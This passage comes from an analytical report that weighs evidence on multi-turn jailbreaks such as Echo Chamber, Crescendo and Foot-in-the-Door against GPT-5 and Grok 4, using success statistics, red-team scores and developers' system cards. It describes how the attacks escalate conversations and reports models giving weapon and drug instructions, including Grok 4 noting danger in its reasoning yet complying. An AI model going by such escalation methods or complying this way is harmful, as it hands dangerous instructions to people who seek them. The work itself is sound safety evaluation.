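A long attack gives a model more chances to slip, so some of its success may have nothing to do with the conversation. Yang and colleagues (2025), whose argument Alobaid and colleagues cite, liken it to resampling, which means sending the same request again and getting a fresh answer. The answers can differ because models choose their words partly at random. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

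1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1%, a hundred tries succeed at least once 63% of the time.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested the effect of repeating requests on Llama 2-7B, a small older model from Meta, using 50 requests from AdvBench. When they sent each request once, with no jailbreak, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times, an LLM judge found at least one success for half of them, and a rough check by hand put the share at 42%. A cruder method that only looked for refusal phrases gave 100%.

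Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model with 160 other requests. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers unusually random, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. Another team, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model. The 83% figure may overstate the power of resampling, because some of the 160 requests were mild, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, and a model might reasonably answer them.

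NeuralTrust checked that every target refused direct requests, but this does not rule out resampling, because Llama 2 also refused the first time. The check does limit how much resampling could explain. If the researchers tried each of the twelve requests once on each of the seven models, they saw 84 refusals in a row. That would be unlikely if the models complied more than about 3.5% of the time on average. At 3.5%, ten new attempts would succeed at most 30% of the time, and reaching Echo Chamber's 45% would take about 17. Repeating the direct request probably can't account for the whole result, unless the runs were long.

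The comparison with DAN is less fair, because DAN used a single message while Echo Chamber could use a whole conversation to recover from a poor answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that success rates for single attempts, repeated attempts and multi-turn attacks measure different things. But DAN failed in all 48 runs on OpenAI's models, which suggests that more tries would not have helped it much there.

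Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with a staged conversation more directly in *SoK*. They asked four models for harmful content in three ways: once, several times with slight rewording after each refusal, and through Foot-in-the-Door, an attack that starts with safe, related topics and gradually moves to more sensitive ones. On GPT-4o the success rates were 12%, 18% and 71%. Compared with asking once, repetition raised the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points across the four models, while the staged conversation raised it by at least 39.

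This is good evidence that the number of messages isn't the only thing that matters, but it has two weaknesses. First, the repeated requests came in one continuous conversation, so the model's earlier refusals were in its context and may have made it refuse again. Fresh conversations, as in the resampling experiments, would be a tougher comparison. Second, Foot-in-the-Door's measured success depends heavily on the judge. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% with its own judge to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%, so the evidence that the conversation matters is stronger for Crescendo.

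### The manual test of Grok 4

Allowing several attempts per task can also make an attack with a modest success rate look almost certain to work, and this affects the only result for Grok 4 in NeuralTrust's paper. Grok 4 was not in the automated test, but Alobaid and colleagues attacked it by hand, along with DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. They asked each model for a racist manifesto, an article calling all vaccines unsafe and instructions for a Molotov cocktail.

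They allowed themselves up to four attempts per task. In most attempts they reworded and resubmitted messages that the model had refused, so the number of tries was higher. They succeeded on 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task, including all three on Grok 4, and failed only on the Molotov cocktail task with GPT-4.1.

The 93% success rate is compatible with the automated 45%, because an attack that works 45% of the time would succeed at least once in four independent tries 91% of the time. For Grok 4 alone, three successes out of three give a 95% interval of 44–100% for success within four attempts. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, the lower end corresponds to a success rate of about 13% per attempt.

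In the July 2025 report, Echo Chamber had to be combined with Crescendo to work on Grok 4. In the manual test, the researchers report success with Echo Chamber alone on all three tasks, including the Molotov cocktail. The extra attempts may explain the difference, or the researchers may have improved the method in the meantime.

### No independent replication so far

No outside group appears to have published a test of Echo Chamber itself. Li and colleagues list it among 45 multi-turn methods in their August 2026 review and group it with Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door, but they ran their experiments on other attacks. Results for Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door make it plausible that Echo Chamber works, but they cannot confirm its success rate or that it outperforms Crescendo.

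NeuralTrust has released its code and the transcripts of the manual attacks, so other researchers could check both. The most useful replication would run each combination many times, with the same limits for every attack and a judge from a different developer. It would also include gpt-5-chat and Grok 4, if those versions are still available.

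## Tests by others and the developers' responses

Nobody outside NeuralTrust seems to have tested Echo Chamber, but other companies attacked GPT-5 and Grok 4 with their own methods in the same weeks. Their results help show how resistant the two models were to begin with, which NeuralTrust's reports leave open.

### GPT-5: SPLX and Tenable

On 8 August 2025, the day of Jordà's report, a red-teaming company published a larger test. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) describes more than 1,000 attack scenarios, which the company ran on GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one that its own "prompt hardening" product had strengthened. Higher scores are better:

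| Model | System prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 11 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 57 | 43 | 57 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | Hardened | 55 | 55 | 52 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | None | 29 | 82 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 81 | 52 | 95 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | Hardened | 97 | 94 | 98 | 99 |

The score of 11 applies to a set-up that few people encounter, because ChatGPT comes with OpenAI's own instructions and filters, and businesses normally write a system prompt for their chatbots. SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), published a month earlier under the company's former name, lists hobbyists' scripts and misconfigured developer keys as typical cases of a model running without a system prompt. The raw score still matters for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants forbidden instructions can pay for API access and leave out the system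 prompt.

Some of the low score has little to do with safety. "Business alignment" includes refusing tasks outside the chatbot's domain and not promoting competitors. A model with no system prompt has not been told its domain or which company it represents, so it is almost certain to fail these tests.

SPLX does not explain how it weights the categories. With the hardened prompt, GPT-5's overall score fell from 57 to 55, although the plain average of its four category scores rose from 61 to 69. The fourth category, trustworthiness, scored 100 both times. The safety score also fell, although SPLX says in its summary that its product "brings GPT-5 to enterprise-grade safety levels".

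The security scores for GPT-4o are also odd. Without a system prompt, the model scored 34 in SplxAI's July post and 82 in August. The scenarios, the scoring or the model may have changed between the two tests. In the August results, a basic safety prompt apparently made the model less secure. The most useful comparison for real products is the one with a basic prompt, where GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in all three categories shown.

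None of these tests used Echo Chamber. The attack SPLX singled out as especially effective disguises the text of a request and does not require the gradual conversation that Echo Chamber relies on.

The security company Tenable ran a test closer to Jordà's. Within 24 hours of GPT-5's release, its researchers obtained instructions for making a Molotov cocktail in four questions, using a version of Crescendo that began by expressing an interest in history. Tenable does not say which variant of GPT-5 it tested, but it refers to "ChatGPT-5", so it may have used the ordinary ChatGPT app. Like Jordà, it reports one success but not how many attempts it made.

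Two companies got the same forbidden content from GPT-5 in a short conversation, so Jordà's result is unlikely to have been a fluke or a mistake. This also makes Echo Chamber look less necessary, since a Crescendo-style conversation was enough. Tenable's post ends with an advertisement for its AI monitoring product, and SPLX's ends with an offer of a free scan. Because both companies were selling something, their agreement with NeuralTrust is weaker evidence than agreement from a university or government laboratory would be, though the basic claim is easy for others to check.

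### How strong Grok 4's safeguards were

The evidence of a weak starting point is stronger for Grok 4. Without a system prompt, SplxAI scored the model 0.3 for security and 0.4 for safety, compared with 34 and 18 for GPT-4o. On the third run, SplxAI's testers got instructions for an improvised explosive using a jailbreak that had been online for more than a year. A basic system prompt, of the kind an average software company might write, raised Grok 4's scores to 91 for security and 99 for safety.

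The hardened prompt raised the scores slightly further, to 94 and 100. But the hardening tool rewrites the prompt and retests it until the model resists the attacks that had worked before, so this process partly accounts for a high score on those attacks.

Ordinary requests sometimes worked as well. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* describes a user's tests of the model on 10 and 11 July, which overlapped with NeuralTrust's own test. The user got detailed answers about chemical weapons, drug synthesis and self-harm. In several cases, the model identified the request as dangerous in its visible reasoning but answered anyway.

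The post collects striking examples but gives no count of refusals. Some of the requests were also less direct than its argument implies, because they alluded to the subject or included a weak educational excuse. They still took far less effort than a multi-turn attack.

Holistic AI, another company that sells AI governance tools, used sets of 100 prompts and scored the answers by hand. Through the official API, Grok 4 responded safely to 85% of plainly harmful prompts but only 10% of jailbreak prompts. With 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the 15% unsafe rate on harmful prompts is about 9–23%. These results count against the claim that the model had no safeguards at all, and suggest that known tricks easily defeated the ones it had.

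Microsoft's Azure catalogue listing for Grok 4 also reports that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than other models Microsoft evaluated and offers there. This is useful evidence because Microsoft was warning customers about a product it wanted them to use.

Pignati's account of blunt attempts failing and milder ones working fits reasonably well with a model that refuses most blunt requests but complies with most disguised ones. It is harder to reconcile with SplxAI's statement that a single simple sentence met "no resistance at all", though SplxAI was counting adversarial prompts and NeuralTrust may have been describing plain ones.

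Much simpler methods also succeeded often against Grok 4, so NeuralTrust's success is poor evidence that Echo Chamber is a powerful attack. Holistic AI's jailbreak prompts worked 90% of the time, and NeuralTrust's combined attack worked 30–67% of the time. The two tests used different requests and probably different standards, so these rates don't show that Echo Chamber was the weaker attack.

Pignati draws two conclusions that the evidence does not support. He infers from SplxAI's scores that xAI had trained Grok 4 mainly against single-message threats, yet single messages defeated the model in that test. He also writes that Echo Chamber and Crescendo work even with a system prompt, but NeuralTrust tested Grok 4 without one, and adding one greatly changed SplxAI's results.

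### What OpenAI had measured

OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5 before anyone attacked it, but the model names make the results easy to misread. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls ChatGPT's fast model gpt-5-main and its slower reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. According to *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, OpenAI offers developers ChatGPT's non-reasoning model under the name gpt-5-chat-latest. Jordà's target was therefore almost certainly gpt-5-main.

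OpenAI tested jailbreaks with a version of StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark. It inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and had a language model grade the answers against its policies. Converted from the card's scores, the shares of unsafe answers are:

| Kind of request | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.6% | 6.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
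| Violence | 5.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The fast model was no safer than GPT-4o on these known attacks, and it gave unsafe answers to requests about non-violent crime 13 times as often as the reasoning model. If an attack worked 6.6% of the time and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Jordà's single success, after an unknown number of attempts, is consistent with such a rate. StrongREJECT is also a poor measure of resistance to Echo Chamber, because it relies on ready-made jailbreaks and has no attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

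The system card's "production benchmarks" use conversations with many turns, representative of what real users send. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main did significantly better on violent and non-violent illicit requests, and significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Such conversations are much easier to handle than ones that somebody has steered towards a forbidden answer.

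OpenAI credits the improvement on illicit requests to safe-completion training. Under the older method, a model judged from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the new method focuses on the answer instead. During training, an answer that breaks the safety policy is penalized according to the severity of the breach. A safe answer is rewarded for helpfulness, which can mean doing what the user asked or explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

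The post's example is a technical question about igniting fireworks. OpenAI o3, which had the older training, treated the question as innocent and gave full calculations. GPT-5 withheld the specifics and pointed to manuals and safety standards. In principle, the new training should help against multi-turn attacks, because it penalises dangerous details in the final answer however innocent the conversation looked. When the attack succeeded against gpt-5-chat, the model therefore failed to do what OpenAI had trained it to do. TechTalks' suggestion that the new training helped the attacker remains possible, but the results on illicit requests are weak evidence against it.

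The human testing focused on gpt-5-thinking. Microsoft's red team, whose findings appear in the card, put it through almost a million adversarial conversations and found it highly resistant to generic single-turn jailbreaks. The team added that tailored multi-turn attacks "may occasionally succeed", though they require great effort and the harm is generally moderate. This finding, published a day before Jordà's report, supports NeuralTrust's general point about multi-turn attacks, although it concerns a different variant.

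It also makes SPLX's results harder to interpret, since the company does not say which variant it tested. In the API, "gpt-5" is the reasoning model. If SPLX used that one, its verdict contradicts Microsoft's. SPLX's chief technology officer, Ante Gojsalic, suggested in CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run very specific tests that are "not industry relevant". That may explain the business alignment scores, but it is a weak explanation for the disagreement about jailbreaks, which both sides tested.

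### Disclosure and replies

In June 2025, according to Abdullahi, NeuralTrust's chief operating officer, Alejandro Domingo Salvador, said the company had notified Google and OpenAI of Echo Chamber. In August, a spokesperson said NeuralTrust had contacted OpenAI about GPT-5 and had not yet heard back, according to *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (Çelebi, 2025). The company's head of growth added that it would be "more than happy" to share its findings, which suggests that OpenAI did not yet have the details.

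Çelebi's article appeared on 12 August, five days after GPT-5's release, so little can be concluded from the silence. NeuralTrust had published its report one day after the release, which left OpenAI almost no time to respond before publication.

OpenAI replied to journalists only in general terms. In SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, a spokesperson said that the company was "continually improving safeguards" and that testers had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming the model. When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's findings, OpenAI pointed to StrongREJECT. Neither reply addressed the conversation Jordà published. Tenable writes that OpenAI said it was implementing fixes, but does not describe them.

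CyberScoop quoted OpenAI's system card as listing more than 9,000 hours of red-teaming, but the current card lists more than 5,000, so OpenAI probably corrected the figure. With over 400 testers, 5,000 hours comes to roughly 12 hours each. The card also describes the campaigns as tests of gpt-5-thinking, so the hours are weak evidence of how thoroughly anyone had attacked the variant that NeuralTrust used.

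xAI does not appear to have answered NeuralTrust in public. On 17 July, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that the company had published no system card for the model and had not responded to Fortune's questions. Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI on safety, said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. The LessWrong user noted on 15 July that xAI had added simple keyword filters, which stopped none of the methods in the post, and a day later described a brief conversation with a member of its safety staff.

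xAI published its safety report, the *Grok 4 Model Card*, in August 2025. It gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered, measured with thousands of queries in several languages. The share was 0.00 for plain requests. When the user's message contained a jailbreak, it was 0.00 through the API and 0.01 on the web.

These results are much better than the model's results a month earlier, but both could easily be right because the set-up had changed. By then xAI had put its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks into the system prompt, and had added filters that reject some classes of request. The card says that including the policy "greatly reduces" harmful answers, but doesn't give the rate without it. This agrees with SplxAI's finding that the system prompt made most of the difference.

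The card's jailbreak test inserts an attack into a request, so it does not cover a conversation that escalates over several turns. xAI lists filters for classes including biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. These would probably cover the toxin among NeuralTrust's three objectives, but xAI would have to rely on its refusal policy for the Molotov cocktail and methamphetamine.

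A month later xAI stopped attackers with a developer key from avoiding the safety prompt on a related model, Grok 4 Fast, by leaving the system prompt blank. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the API adds a fixed reminder of the safety policy before anything the customer writes, and it also filters inputs.

### How the claims travelled

The trade press mostly repeated the companies' claims, and readers could easily mistake its articles for independent confirmation. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* combined NeuralTrust's report with SPLX's and advised readers to treat the raw model with "extreme caution", but SecurityWeek ran no test of its own. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) relayed a Dark Reading article. For Grok 4, SC Media summarised a Hackread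 article that itself summarised NeuralTrust's report.

Some accounts also contain errors. Çelebi writes that the "identical" method had worked on earlier GPT models, Gemini and Grok 4, but the attack on Grok 4 had used Crescendo instead of storytelling. *AI Social Engineering*, a United Nations University blog post, presents SPLX's overall scores as "safety" percentages and says that GPT-5 with basic safety measures failed 43% of the business alignment tests. SPLX gave the model a score of 43, and higher scores are better, so if the scores are pass rates, it failed 57%.

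The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, also recorded the claims in a database. OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* classifies the demonstration as an "AI incident", and OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* does the same for GPT-5. The database distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it might. But nobody seems to have been hurt in either case, because the instructions went to researchers who were trying to get them. The Grok 4 entry describes the harm as "potential" but then concludes that it was real.

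An AI system wrote the reasoning in both entries, and a notice says that they do not represent the OECD's official views. The Grok 4 entry is based on five trade articles about the same NeuralTrust report. The listings indicate how much coverage the reports received but provide no further evidence about whether the attacks worked.

A journalist can check a jailbreak claim better by trying the attack, as Axios did in July 2026. The security company Mindgard had found a prompt that got Grok to produce sexual and violent images. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tested the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and shared a video of the prompt working that weekend.

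Both could be telling the truth. An attack that works one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The test concerned images and a different attack, so it doesn't bear on whether Echo Chamber worked in 2025. A reporter could have told the public more about Echo Chamber's reliability than all the coverage did by trying Jordà's conversation a dozen times on gpt-5-chat and counting the refusals.

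### Newer models

Developers' published jailbreak tests changed slowly after the 2025 reports. OpenAI again used an adapted version of StrongREJECT for GPT-5.1. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses the earlier single-turn refusal test, though xAI also describes training the model against various adversarial attacks.

Outside researchers have tested more persistent attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The researchers ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Most attacks failed, and fixed tricks for disguising text had almost stopped working. Most successes came from adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses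 to improve the next attempt.

An adaptive attack doesn't have to be a multi-turn conversation, since a program can keep rewriting one message and send each version in a new conversation. The study is still relevant to NeuralTrust's methods because it found that these models were notably good at resisting deceptive framing, such as a cover story, but weaker against sustained search. It also found that newer versions are not always more robust.

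These results are not directly comparable with NeuralTrust's. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that multi-turn studies report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether one harmful reply counts as a success or the model must complete a harmful task. Pignati gives no turn limit for the Grok 4 test.

A complicated jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Anthropic, measured this effect with 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort. Zhu and colleagues write that better safeguards are pushing attackers towards more complex methods, but they advise developers not to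 count on that complexity to make a successful jailbreak less useful.
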